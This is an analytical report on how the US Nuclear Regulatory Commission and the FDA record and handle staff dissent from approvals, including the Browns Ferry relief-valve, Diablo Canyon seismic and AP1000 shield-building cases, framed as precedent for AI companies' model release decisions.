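# Recorded technical dissent in high-stakes approvals: nuclear and drug regulation as precedents for AI releases

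## Reviewers, decision-makers and the written record of disagreement

Recorded dissent is a reviewer's written, attributable disagreement with a decision, kept in that decision's file. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, have long experience with it. At both agencies, specialists examine the evidence and an official with legal authority decides. Sometimes the official approves what a specialist opposed (an override). Companies that build advanced AI models face a similar decision whenever they make a new model available (a release decision), and their own experts sometimes object too.

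### One approval, two documents

In December 2024 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility, asked the NRC to change the licence rules for pressure relief valves at its three Browns Ferry reactors. These valves open when steam pressure in the reactor gets too high. The request, TVA's *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2024), relies on a safety evaluation that NRC staff had sent to an industry group that September. TVA's assessment of the change is six pages long and does not mention any disagreement within the NRC. Anyone who read only those pages would learn that NRC staff had examined and accepted the change.

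In March 2024 Robert Beaton, a senior nuclear engineer who had worked on the review from the beginning, filed an NRC *Non-Concurrence Process* form objecting to the draft evaluation. A non-concurrence is a formal objection to a draft document, made before the agency's position is final.

Each relief valve has a set opening pressure, and plants test how far the valves have drifted from it. Almost all plants are allowed a drift of up to 3 percent either way. That limit was in the technical specifications, the part of a licence that an operator cannot change without the NRC's approval. The proposal moved it to a document that the operator controls, so an operator could raise the limit without showing the NRC all the supporting analysis.

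Beaton was worried about the discharge pipes. A valve that opens late lets pressure build in the reactor vessel, which the proposal addressed, but the late opening also puts more force on the pipe that carries the steam away. An earlier analysis of the Hope Creek plant had found that the vessel could tolerate valves opening at least 11 percent above their set pressure, while one discharge pipe could tolerate only 3 percent. Beaton also calculated that a valve set at 1,121 pounds per square inch with a 3 percent drift opens at about 1,155, as does a valve set at 1,100 with a 5 percent drift. Under the proposal, the NRC would expect to see the calculations for the higher setting but not for the wider drift.

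Scott Krepel, a branch chief, wrote the agency's reply on the same form. He argued that the licence condition for the valves concerned only pressure in the vessel, quoting the NRC's standard wording. In his view, past reviews of pipe loads did not amount to a policy. He added that operators would stay responsible for the pipes, and that a separate rule would still require them to go to the NRC if a change met certain criteria. He did not accept that Beaton's two valves were quite the same case, because a plant would still have to reset its valves to within 1 percent and track their drift. He granted that no other licence condition protected the discharge pipes. A deputy division director approved the reply on April 3, and the cover sheet lists the outcome as "continued to non-concur".

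Krepel may well have been right, but a later reader can use the form to see where to look. TVA reasoned in its request that the accident analyses treat the valves as a group, not individually. Beaton had argued that an individual valve can matter for the pipes.

### Who reviews and who decides

At the NRC, engineers work in branches, which are grouped into divisions and then into offices, each led by an office director. Most of these offices report to the Executive Director for Operations, the senior staff official. Five commissioners appointed by the president rank above the Executive Director. The decision-maker is whoever has authority to approve the matter, often someone far down the hierarchy. For example, a branch chief was to sign the relief-valve evaluation. Office names in older cases may not match the current organization chart because the agency has begun its largest reorganization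 since 1987, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026).

Larger questions go to the commissioners. In February 2026 King, the Executive Director, asked them to approve cuts to routine plant inspections (*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King 2026). Together with earlier changes, the cuts would reduce direct inspection hours by 38 percent. One or more staff members had filed a non-concurrence about the threshold at which inspectors write up a finding, and King enclosed it along with the response to it.

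The FDA's drug center has a similar hierarchy. Specialists in medicine, statistics, toxicology and other disciplines review an application. Division and office heads rank above them, followed by the center director and the FDA commissioner. A separate center handles vaccines and gene therapies. The drug center's policy, FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), gives each decision one designated decision-maker. Reviewers record their views in the file whether or not they disagree, and the decision-maker adds a memorandum explaining how any differences affected the outcome. An older FDA procedure describes the resulting collection of reviews and letters, called the "action package". The agency discloses some of it after approval.

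An AI company judges its own product. Evaluation teams test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking. Safeguard teams build protections against misuse and try to break them. An internal safety committee, whose name and powers vary, reads the results and makes a recommendation. Executives usually decide whether to release the model, and the board of directors oversees the executives. The company describes much of this process in its frontier safety framework, which it publishes and can rewrite. The NRC and the FDA are separate from the applicant, but in an AI company the applicant, the reviewer and the decision-maker all work for the same employer, and delay costs it money.

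Experts in that position can disagree without anyone having been careless. A safeguard that survives weeks of attack may still fail against a method nobody tried. Testers also have to guess who will misuse the model and how much harm would follow, and no test can settle how much risk is acceptable. In the case of the NRC's inspection paper, King could draw on 25 years of reactor data, over which the yearly number of "precursor" events, faults that might have led towards a serious accident, had fallen by about 60 percent. NRC staff still disagreed about where to set a threshold. A team judging a new AI model has much less evidence, so a file that contains no disagreement may mean that nobody asked for dissenting views.

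### Advice, dissent, escalation and veto

Discussions of overrides often run together advising, recording dissent, escalating and holding a veto. They give a reviewer very different amounts of power.

An adviser offers an opinion for the decision-maker to weigh. The NRC's statutory advisory body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, is a group of experts independent of the staff. The FDA convenes advisory committees of outside experts, who often vote, but their votes do not bind the agency. An adviser's influence depends partly on who chooses the questions. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the safeguards committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant matters, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The commissioners may hear less from the committee on other topics.

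Recording dissent means putting a disagreement in the file under one's own name. NRC documents carry a block that lists the people who must review them. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015), a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes an inspection report on the Oconee plant that ten people had reviewed. If one of them had refused to approve it, the block would have shown a non-concurrence next to that person's name instead of an approval.

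Under the NRC's (2020) directive on non-concurrence, a reviewer who disagrees may ask to be removed from the concurrence list, and the agency then deletes the entry from the official copy. The supervisor must tell the signer about the disagreement, but people who read the official copy later won't see it. If a reviewer files a non-concurrence form but later agrees, the official copy doesn't show the objection either, though the NRC keeps the form. A signature block that shows no objections is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed.

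Escalation takes a disagreement to someone above or outside the chain that produced the disputed position. Staff at the FDA's drug center can appeal one level at a time up to the center director, and from there to the commissioner's office. Whoever decides the appeal should also take over signing the underlying decision, so authority over that decision moves too. Escalation is milder in an NRC non-concurrence, where a senior manager above the signer must approve the reply but the original signer still signs. The NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* distinguishes this objection to a draft from a differing professional opinion, which challenges a position the agency has already adopted. Under a later directive (NRC, 2023), a panel of knowledgeable employees reviews the opinion before a senior manager decides.

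Neither agency's dissent procedure gives an individual reviewer a veto, meaning the power to stop a decision until the reviewer agrees. The closest equivalent at the NRC is a pause, because the signer normally waits for the written reply, though the 2020 directive allows exceptions in rare circumstances. An employee who continues to non-concur must still do any assigned work on the document. An override is one of the ordinary outcomes under these rules, although people sometimes speak of it as a breakdown of the procedure. Any fair complaint concerns how the decision-maker handled the objection.

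The NRC revised both procedures in March 2026, chiefly to make them faster, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Some details in the 2020 and 2023 directives may therefore be out of date.

### What a written objection can do, and what it cannot

The most immediate use of recorded dissent is to inform the decision. Under the 2020 directive, NRC managers must send the completed form to everyone whose agreement the document needs, and people who had already agreed may withdraw their agreement. If senior managers send the document to the commissioners, the form goes with it.

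The form also requires the decision-maker's side to give reasons. When the objector asks for a written evaluation, it should contain enough detail that "an independent reader can understand the basis for the decision". Before writing it, the coordinator must agree on a summary of the issues with the objector. This seems useful because it makes it harder to answer a weaker argument than the one the objector made. Krepel's concession about the discharge pipes came out of this exchange, and probably no one would have written it down otherwise.

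Later dissenters can use the written record of earlier disagreements. In 2025 two senior engineers and a branch chief objected to a letter that interpreted a safety regulation for the BWRX-300, a new reactor design from GE-Hitachi. In the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025), they argued in part that management had recently taken a contrary position in its answer to an earlier differing view, and they quoted that answer. Legislators can also request objections that were written down rather than only voiced in meetings. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion on the reforms under a 2025 executive order, along with management's response to each.

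Written dissent also establishes responsibility. The relief-valve form names the objector, the supervisor, the coordinator and the approving manager, with dates. If a discharge pipe failed, the agency could not claim that nobody had raised the possibility. The record protects the decision-maker too, because they can cite reasons written at the time instead of reconstructing them under questioning.

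Even so, the objection may be wrong and the reply poor. In her required section of the form, Beaton's supervisor praised his willingness to come forward, wrote that the subject was outside her expertise, and declined to comment on whether he was right. Her entry was candid but added nothing to the engineering analysis. An AI company that copied the form without finding people able to assess the objections would get many entries like hers.

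The record also may not reach the public. The NRC deleted so much of the BWRX-300 objection before releasing it that an outsider can follow the staff's complaints about process but can hardly follow the technical dispute. The objection to the inspection changes went to the commissioners in a non-public enclosure. A form also doesn't capture the concerns of people who stay silent because they expect to be punished for speaking up. Regulators call that silence a chilling effect, and it can occur even if no one has been punished.

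### How the cases were chosen

The following sections cover reactor, drug and AI cases with enough public information to trace the objection, the decision and at least part of what came afterwards. These cases are useful for studying how a procedure works under strain, but they are poor evidence of how often dissenters turn out to be right.

Formal dissent is rare. King told Nuclear News that the NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and that staff invoke the formal process about ten times or fewer. The well-known overrides are a small and unrepresentative share of formal dissents, because investigators and journalists hardly ever go back to the file unless an accident or a failed drug follows. An objection that persuades the manager produces no override, so the procedure's successes tend to go unnoticed.

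Publication further narrows the sample of cases. Under the NRC's 2020 directive, a form is normally not made public if the objector prefers that or did not ask for a written reply, and managers decide whether to release the rest. Objections at AI companies are probably even harder to sample, because the files are private and an objection tends to become known only when the company or an employee talks about it publicly.

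## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles a differing professional opinion

The NRC has had a procedure since 1980 for handling a differing professional opinion (DPO), which is an objection to a position the agency has already adopted. It has overhauled the procedure several times, largely because staff who had used it complained.

### How the procedure took shape

At first, the NRC had a single formal process for handling a differing professional opinion (DPO). A 1987 review found it rigid, slow and heavy on paperwork, so the NRC added an informal stage before it. Employees first filed a "differing professional view", which a panel in their own office or region examined. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could file a DPO with the Executive Director for Operations or the commissioners, who convened another panel.

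The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) criticized this two-stage version. Managers picked two of the three panel members, and the chair was a manager. In one case, the panel members all reported to a director who disagreed with the objector. They rejected the objection, but a second panel, whose members did not report to that director, reversed the decision. A former employee told the auditors that one panel member had in effect checked his own calculations. The auditors also found that the agency had no accurate list of its DPOs, and that a division director had ignored improvements that the office director had accepted.

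Management agreed with most of the recommendations but objected to the auditors' talk of "resolving" disputes. In a written reply that the NRC Office of the Inspector General attached to the audit, managers argued that the process is "about disclosure, not about consensus". They wanted people to judge it by whether the disclosure was accurate, complete and timely, not by whether the objector or the manager liked the outcome. That seems a fair test for a procedure that gives nobody a veto. A badly chosen panel can still fail it by misreading an objection and passing the error on to the decision-maker.

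Five managers and a union officer reviewed the program for the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002). They read all 47 cases that the agency had received and processed since 1994 and concluded that staff were going through the same formal process twice. They thought the real informal stage was when an employee talked to colleagues and supervisors before filing anything. A consultant surveyed about 20 other federal agencies for them and found less formal arrangements, although the Department of Energy had modelled its process on the NRC's.

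The reviewers also looked for objectors who deserved recognition. They judged 13 of the 47 cases significant enough to merit it, and the agency had already recognized the objectors in six of those. Two of the other seven cases had led to what the reviewers called "changed and improved regulatory decisions". The number of changed decisions may be higher, since the reviewers did not describe the results of the six cases already recognized.

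A new directive, NRC (2004), adopted most of the reviewers' proposals. It dropped the first stage, created a program manager to oversee every case, and set limits of 60 calendar days for routine cases and 120 for complex ones. An objector who lost could still appeal, but the appeal did not go to a second panel.

The 2004 rules also had drawbacks for objectors. The agency had routinely published the releasable parts of a DPO file, but the 2002 reviewers feared that this would discourage people from filing, so the new rules made publication depend on the objector's request. The new rules also eliminated the second panel, which had reversed the first in the auditors' example. They kept the objector's own superiors off the panel, but the office director still chose its members, so the rules might not have prevented the auditors' case.

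The NRC's 2015 directive gave the program manager the lead in forming panels. It also limited differing professional opinions to objections to established agency positions, whereas the 2004 version had also allowed objections to proposed practices. Contractors could use the program, and staff could use it to object to administrative matters. In July 2023 the NRC added a quick settlement stage, let deputy directors decide cases and set new time goals. The March 2026 revision cut those goals, so the periods below are the 2023 ones.

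### Open door, non-concurrence and DPO

Employees should normally take a disagreement to their supervisor first. These conversations have no time limit and don't require a written record. If they don't resolve the disagreement, the employee has three options.

| Route | What it covers | Who may use it | Who replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | Any work-related concern | Any employee | The supervisor or manager whom the employee approaches |
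| Non-concurrence | A draft that is collecting sign-offs | Employees who wrote the draft, contributed to it, or must review or sign off on it | Normally the senior manager above the person who will sign |
| DPO | A position the agency has adopted | Employees and contractors | An office director, a regional administrator or a deputy, after a panel has reported |

The open door policy is the broadest route, since an employee can bypass their immediate supervisor and go to any manager in the agency. It does not involve a panel.

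Non-concurrence is for people already working on the document. Under the NRC's 2020 directive, they cannot file until the draft is formally out for sign-off, and they should normally submit the form within five business days of saying they will. They give their reasons and propose alternatives, and a supervisor who agrees can join the objection on the same form. If the senior manager who would normally approve the reply is also the objector's immediate supervisor, the next senior manager takes over.

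A non-concurrence has no fixed deadline. Its timing depends on the draft's due date, which the signer should move if the objection needs more time. Managers may not hold the objector responsible for the delay. The NRC also lets the signer invite a doubter to file a non-concurrence, because dealing with a disagreement before the decision may take less effort than reopening the decision afterwards.

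An employee who loses a non-concurrence can still file a DPO on the same concern once the agency has issued the document. Robert Beaton, who never agreed to the relief-valve evaluation, could have challenged the final version this way.

### What the objector has to write

A DPO must concern a position that the agency has stated in a signed and dated document. On the form, the objector summarizes that position, cites the document, and explains how their own view differs. They must also describe the safety or security significance of the issue, assess the consequences of not adopting their view, and propose alternatives. They then rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low.

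The form is much longer than it used to be. The 1999 rules, which the NRC reprinted in 2002, required an objector to supply only the agency's position, their own view, and the consequences of rejecting that view. Those three items are still the most important. An engineer may be sure that a calculation is wrong without having worked out what the error would do to a plant, and a manager needs to know both. The ratings help the agency set a schedule, but they are less useful on their own because they record the objector's opinion and a "high" rating triggers nothing automatically.

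In the remaining items, the objector names the expertise a panel would need and can propose panel members in order of preference. They state whether they want managers to consider releasing the file to the public and whether the issue bears on a decision pending before the commissioners. They must confirm that they discussed the matter informally and say with whom, or explain what prevented it. The NRC asks objectors to refer to people by title or organization rather than by name.

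In 2000 the NRC Office of the Inspector General described an employee who felt strongly about an issue but never filed because a supervisor had refused him time to write it up. Employees may now prepare a DPO during working hours, but they must agree on the amount of time with their immediate supervisor. For contractors, the agency can add money to the contract to cover the cost.

### Filing confidentially

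An employee who wants to remain anonymous to colleagues can give an unsigned DPO to a manager or the program manager, if that person agrees to act as a surrogate. The surrogate submits the DPO and relays questions and answers between the employee and everyone else. The NRC removes identifying details from public summaries.

The protection is limited because the agency promises only reasonable efforts and anyone can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act. A technical objection may also identify its writer if few people know the subject, though the directive does not cover this.

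The program does not accept anonymous submissions, though the agency may refer them to its investigators, its Inspector General or its separate program for safety allegations. The directive does not explain why they are excluded, but a panel has to be able to question the objector, at least indirectly through a surrogate.

### What the program does not accept

The NRC's differing professional opinion program excludes matters on which the staff have not yet taken a position, because employees can raise those through non-concurrence or informal discussion. It also excludes matters the commissioners are reviewing. An issue that has already gone through the program cannot return unless there is significant new information. Employment grievances, subjects of collective bargaining and allegations of misconduct are handled through other procedures.

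Commissioners cannot file a differing professional opinion, and neither can staff in certain confidential or policy-making posts. A lawyer who represents the agency in a case cannot use the program to dispute the issues in that case, although other agency lawyers can.

The NRC's 2004 rules also excluded "frivolous" objections, but the 2023 list omits that word. This probably helps objectors a little, because a manager can more easily call an unwelcome argument frivolous than show that it repeats an old one.

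### Screening and rapid resolution

The program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the program, screen each submission, aiming to finish within 10 business days. They can consult a roster of experts, known as the Tiger Team, on whether the issue is a repeat, how urgent it is and who might review it. If they refuse the submission, the program manager must give the objector reasons and suggest other routes for raising the issue. The NRC does not set out a way to appeal a refusal.

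The program manager may also try to settle the case quickly, which the agency calls rapid resolution. The objector usually meets with the manager who would decide the case, sometimes with technical staff or lawyers present. The goal is to finish within 10 business days of screening. If the two agree on what to do and the objector withdraws the DPO, the case closes. Otherwise it goes to a panel.

Rapid resolution could save months when the manager agrees with the objector, who can still insist on a full review. It also makes the program harder to study later. The agency keeps the file of a withdrawn DPO as an official record, but limits it to internal use and leaves it off the internal website where staff can look up closed cases. Colleagues may therefore learn less from an objection that succeeds at this stage than from one that fails after a full review.

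### The review panel

The program manager forms the panel together with the director of the Office of Enforcement, the decision-maker and the objector. It normally has three members, including one from the objector's list of names if there is one. The enforcement director and the decision-maker can choose a larger or smaller panel after consulting the Tiger Team.

The NRC applies its strictest rules to the panel's chair, who must be a senior executive or senior-level adviser, normally from an office other than the one handling the objection. The objector's immediate supervisor and that supervisor's boss can never chair the panel, and the chair should if possible come from outside the objector's chain of command. No panel member should have authority over the objector. As far as possible, the panel should exclude people who helped form the disputed position or have a conflict of interest.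 Only the Executive Director can approve exceptions.

These rules address many of the complaints from 2000. However, "normally" and "to the extent possible" still allow a compromised panel when few people understand the subject. The restriction on offices applies only to the chair, so the other two members could still work for the office under challenge. The decision-maker also helps choose the people who will advise on the case. The objector's nominee helps balance the panel but, as one of three members, cannot control the findings.

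Once the panel is formed, its members meet with the objector to seek agreement on a short summary of the issues, as the coordinator does in a non-concurrence. If the objector does not reply within 10 business days, the panel can proceed with the issues as it understands them from the form.

The agreed summary then fixes the scope of the review. The 2002 reviewers at the NRC heard from objectors that panels failed to address all their points, and from managers that cases grew along the way. A written summary helps with both complaints. But an objector who finds a better argument halfway through may have to file again, because the enforcement director and the decision-maker must both approve any new issue.

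The panel can examine records, interview staff and ask other offices for help. For specialized questions, it can consult the agency's standing advisory committees or outside experts, such as those at national laboratories. Under the NRC's 2023 directive, the objector's "qualifications or possible motives" should not be a factor in the review. An engineer who resents a supervisor may still have found a real error, and a junior employee may have noticed something a specialist missed. If the panel weighed character, colleagues would also have a reason to stay quiet.

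The panel's goal is to report within 75 business days. Its report must meet the same standard of detail as a written reply to a non-concurrence, and the objector should receive a copy.

### The decision and its effect in the meantime

The panel's recommendations do not bind the decision-maker. The NRC states that "decision authority lies fully with the DPO decision-maker". Although the panel is meant to be independent, the person who rules on its report is normally the head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy.

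There is a case for this arrangement because the office head is responsible for the work and may have to consider matters outside the panel's narrow scope, and because a panel can be wrong. The risk is that a manager will reject a finding because accepting it would be embarrassing or expensive. The main protection is that the objector has the panel's report and can compare it with the decision.

The agency has strengthened that protection since 2004. Under the older rules, an office director could return a report to the panel with comments and receive a revised version. A decision-maker who finds a report incomplete or unclear must now request an addendum in writing and send the objector a copy. Under the directive, such requests should be rare.

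The decision-maker should issue a decision within 30 business days of receiving the report. The decision is a memorandum to the objector that gives the outcome, the reasons and any follow-up work. The decision-maker should consider meeting the objector before deciding but does not have to. As with a non-concurrence, an objector who loses must still do any assigned work.

A decision-maker who completely agrees with the objection can skip the panel. Otherwise the stages add up to 135 business days (more than six months): 10 for screening, 10 for rapid resolution, 10 to form the panel, 75 for the report and 30 for the decision. In 2004, the NRC allowed 120 calendar days, or about four months, for complex cases. Both figures are goals that managers can extend with permission, and the 2023 directive warns against letting the schedule override the safety significance or complexity of an issue.

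The NRC's 2023 directive does not suspend the disputed position during those months. Unlike a draft awaiting the reply to a non-concurrence, the position is already in force, and it stays in force unless a manager intervenes. The program manager must alert senior managers to any submission that appears to involve an immediate threat to public health or safety, or that may bear directly on a decision pending before the commissioners. Managers then act "as appropriate", at their discretion.

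Filing a differing professional opinion does not automatically halt the disputed decision, which is probably the procedure's largest practical weakness. If the agency has approved a change at a reactor and an engineer thinks the approval unsafe, the plant can keep relying on the approval while the panel works. An automatic halt may have been left out for good reason, since it would let a single employee stop any decision for half a year by filing. But an objector who sees an urgent danger has to persuade a manager at the start, before the panel has examined the evidence.

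### Appeals

An employee who disagrees with the decision has 15 business days to appeal. The Executive Director handles appeals from offices that report to the Executive Director, and the commissioners handle the rest. Contractors can file a differing professional opinion but cannot appeal.

The appeal must stay within the agreed summary of issues and should focus on technical flaws in the decision. Under the NRC's 2004 rules, objectors could also point to procedural weaknesses. The current appeal is therefore less suited to a complaint that the panel was biased than to a complaint that it made a calculation error.

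The original decision-maker writes a statement of views on the contested points, aiming to finish within 10 business days. The NRC then requires a meeting to settle the schedule and make sure everyone understands the dispute. The objector can ask for a separate meeting with the person hearing the appeal, without the panel or the original decision-maker. The review doesn't require a new panel. The person hearing the appeal can conduct it however they think best, and may consult the original panel, the objector or other staff.

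The goal for the whole appeal is 77 business days. An employee who used the full 15 days to file could wait 227 business days, or about ten and a half months, from the original submission to the final decision, even if everyone met the 2023 goals. The written decision, which must again give detailed reasons, is final and closes the case.

### What goes on file and who can read it

While a case is open, staff can see on an internal website that it exists and what it concerns. The NRC restricts the documents to people who need them and forbids anyone to use them to influence the panel or the decision-maker. An objector may discuss the details with colleagues. They may also discuss them at a public meeting of the safeguards advisory committee, provided they coordinate with their managers first and protect sensitive information.

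When the case closes, the program manager assembles a file containing at least the objection, the memorandum that set up the panel, the panel's report and the decision. If there was an appeal, the file also includes the appeal, the decision-maker's statement of views and the final ruling. The agency keeps the file for 30 years. Employees can find closed cases on the internal website, including ones the public cannot see, though managers can restrict access to sensitive files.

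The objector says whether they want managers to consider releasing the case to the public, and can ask the agency to remove their name. The DPO decision-maker has the last word on which parts to release, whatever the objector prefers, after consulting the agency's lawyers where necessary. The manager who answered the objection therefore also controls how much of the exchange outsiders can read. The agency has legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as security information or a company's proprietary data, but another official could decide what to withhold on those grounds.

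Other rules bring an objection to particular readers' attention. As with a non-concurrence, the case file must accompany any related document sent to the commissioners, although the document's signer can choose not to mention the objection there. If the NRC has sought public comment on a document and the related DPO is public, the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, must mention the DPO. When a DPO is relevant to a case before the licensing board, which holds hearings on disputed licences, the decision-maker and the agency's lawyers also consider whether to notify the board.

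### Follow-up and reprisal

An objection may lead to further work even when the objector loses. When it does, the decision-maker assigns the tasks in a separate memorandum, and the responsible office sets completion dates. The NRC requires managers to keep the objector informed and to explain any delay. The program manager records progress, and the enforcement director can report serious or repeated delays to the Executive Director or the commissioners. These rules make it easier to notice the kind of failure that the auditors found in 2000, when a division ignored agreed improvements, but the directive sets no penalty for it.

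The directive also prohibits reprisal by managers or colleagues, which it defines to include harassment, intimidation, retaliation and discrimination. Anyone who punishes an employee for using the program, or discourages its use, may face discipline. Managers must make sure that participation does not count against an employee in performance appraisals, and must act on allegations of reprisal. An employee who believes someone has retaliated can go to a supervisor, another manager, the Inspector General or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency. The employee can also use a grievance procedure or the NRC's policy on retaliation for raising safety concerns.

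The NRC also states that a supervisor may start or continue an unrelated personnel action against someone who has filed a DPO. Without this rule, filing would protect an employee from discipline for anything. But supervisors seldom say that a poor appraisal or a transfer is punishment, and the directive contains no test for distinguishing an unrelated action from a retaliatory one.

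## Three reactor decisions taken over staff objections

The objectors lost in the three cases below, but objectors at the NRC sometimes win. They did in the auditors' example from 2000 and in at least two of the 47 cases reviewed in 2002. That count excludes non-concurrences, which can change a draft before anyone outside the agency sees it.

### Diablo Canyon's earthquake faults

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs two reactors at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast. In November 2008 it told the NRC that it had discovered an earthquake zone, the Shoreline fault, about a mile offshore. In later notes, the NRC placed the fault about 600 metres from the plant. In January 2011 PG&E reported that the Shoreline fault and two others nearby, Los Osos and San Luis Bay, could shake the site harder than the earthquake in the plant's main safety analysis.

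Michael Peck, the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, concluded that the reactors were operating outside their licence. His objection, the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion* on the plant, compares estimates of peak ground acceleration in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

| Earthquake | Peak ground acceleration |
|---|---|
| Double Design Earthquake (main safety analysis) | 0.40 g |
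| Los Osos fault | 0.60 g |
| Shoreline fault | 0.62 g |
| San Luis Bay fault | 0.70 g |
| Hosgri fault (separate evaluation) | 0.75 g |

The Double Design Earthquake and the Hosgri evaluation date from the original licensing. PG&E used the Double Design Earthquake to meet a federal requirement to show that the reactors could shut down safely after the strongest shaking that active faults could produce at the site. While the plant was under construction, oil company geoscientists discovered the Hosgri fault a few miles offshore. PG&E argued that the fault did not count as active under the rules, and the NRC disagreed. They compromised on a separate evaluation of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the fault, for which the NRC let PG&E use different and mostly less cautious methods.

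NRC staff found that shaking from each of the three new faults would fall below the Hosgri figure. They believed PG&E had already shown that the plant could survive shaking that strong. They told the company to add the Shoreline fault to its safety report as a lesser case of the Hosgri earthquake.

Peck replied that peak ground acceleration is a poor guide to the strain on a pump or a pipe. Engineers have to calculate how the shaking travels through the building, and the result depends on assumptions such as damping, the share of the energy that the structure absorbs. Peck (2015) explained in *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer* that the Hosgri evaluation assumed more damping, cut the shaking applied to structures by about 20 percent, and relaxed some requirements for material strength. It therefore often produced smaller loads from a larger earthquake. For the mechanisms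 that move the control rods, PG&E had calculated about twice as much load from the Double Design Earthquake as from Hosgri.

Peck thought the staff should have evaluated the new faults using the Double Design methods. He expected the San Luis Bay fault to produce loads far beyond the equipment's limits. According to his objection, PG&E's own staff had indicated in December 2010 that even the Shoreline fault's shaking was too strong to pass under those methods.

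The licence required a shutdown if PG&E could not show that certain safety equipment would work. Peck wanted the NRC to enforce that rule until PG&E proved that the equipment could withstand the shaking or the agency formally changed or waived the requirements. He was concerned about the loss of safety margin and the precedent for other plants. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, a summary of his objection, notes no immediate or significant safety issue.

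Peck filed the DPO almost three years after the resident inspectors first raised the problem. In October 2010 they asked to list it as unresolved in an inspection report, but their regional office refused. A regional manager then asked PG&E to assess the equipment. PG&E declined, quoting a 2009 letter in which the NRC stated that the existing analysis remained valid. NRC staff had written that letter after reviewing PG&E's own preliminary work, so each was relying on the other's assurance.

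In October 2011 PG&E applied to make the Hosgri methods the official basis for the safe-shutdown requirement, but the NRC did not accept the application for review. Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), a group critical of the plant, told the Senate that the application fell short of the NRC's requirements in scores of places. Peck used both formal routes, filing a non-concurrence and then, on July 19, 2013, the DPO, according to Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*.

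The review panel ruled against Peck, the local newspaper New Times reported. He appealed, and Mark Satorius, the Executive Director for Operations, rejected the appeal on September 9, 2014. The NRC responded that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method" for the new earthquake information, according to the Santa Barbara Independent.

Peck's argument about the licence seems to have been the stronger one. If PG&E could already judge new faults by the Hosgri methods, it is hard to see why it applied for permission to do so. PG&E's engineering vice president told the inspectors that the NRC had once agreed to judge new earthquake data against a study completed in 1988, and that the agreement had been left out of the licence file by mistake. But an undocumented agreement is a weak basis for departing from the licence.

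The NRC's position looks stronger on whether the plant was dangerous, because it had already accepted the Hosgri evaluation as evidence that the reactors could shut down safely. That judgment probably depends on whether one sees the Hosgri methods as realistic or as a bargain struck to settle a licensing dispute. A licence amendment would have tested those methods against the NRC's own criteria, with public notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

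Peck had asked the agency to make his objection public. The Associated Press reported it on August 25, 2014, while his appeal was still open. The NRC published its response the morning after Satorius's decision, and PG&E released a new earthquake study within an hour, according to New Times' *Solid Ground*. Internal NRC emails from that day mark the case file as urgent, and the next morning an official told Peck it was public.

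The reactors kept running. PG&E's new study extended the Shoreline fault further south and raised its estimated magnitude from 6.5 to 6.7. The company's next assessment, the *2015 Seismic Hazard Reevaluation Report*, partly supported Peck. Citing a 2012 NRC letter, PG&E compared its latest estimate of the shaking with the Double Design Earthquake, as Peck had wanted. The estimate exceeded the Double Design Earthquake at frequencies between 1 and 10 hertz, which include the 3 to 8.5 hertz range that Peck had written affects plant equipment most.

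Because of that result, PG&E had to evaluate earthquake risk more fully. The result confirmed that the expected shaking exceeded the level in the original analysis, but did not show that any equipment would fail. Years of safe operation would not settle the dispute either, because it concerns a rare event.

Outside groups continued to raise concerns about the plant's earthquake risk. Friends of the Earth argued in a petition, described in the NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017), that treating the Shoreline fault as a lesser Hosgri case did not ensure an adequate safety margin. Three groups filed another petition in March 2024, and the NRC issued a decision on it in 2025.

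### The AP1000 shield building

The shield building of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor protects the containment from storms and flying debris, holds up a large tank of emergency cooling water, and directs the air that cools the containment. Much of its wall is concrete between two steel plates tied together by steel bars. The NRC had never reviewed such extensive use of this construction in a structure critical to safety.

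In October 2009 the NRC told Westinghouse that it had not shown that parts of the building could withstand the required loads, Power Magazine reported. Westinghouse then thickened the steel plates, added tie bars, and redesigned the roof and the connections. By late 2010 NRC staff agreed that the roof, the connections and the most heavily loaded sections of wall were acceptable, but they still disagreed about the other 60 percent of the wall. The tie bars were about one-sixth of the wall's thickness apart in the heavily loaded sections and about half the thickness apart in the disputed ones.

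Westinghouse tested samples of both kinds of wall. A sample of the disputed kind failed in a brittle way, breaking suddenly, under a force at right angles to its surface. A ductile wall bends first and absorbs energy, so it is more likely to survive an earthquake stronger than its designers expected. In another test, with the force running along the wall, the equipment reached its limit before the sample failed, so Westinghouse used published data on similar structures to supply the missing result.

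John Ma, a senior structural engineer at the NRC, refused to concur with the draft safety evaluation. In *Dissenting View on the AP1000 Shield Building Safety Evaluation Report* (2010), Ma argued that nobody had shown the building could absorb the energy of an earthquake or a heavy impact. The design departed from the American Concrete Institute's code, which the NRC used to review other reinforced concrete structures. Ma thought it wrong to apply a lower standard to a building with more safety functions than most. He also distrusted the computer models because he believed engineers should rely only on design methods confirmed by tests. Ma reported that two outside specialists the NRC had consulted also wanted Westinghouse to redesign the disputed sections.

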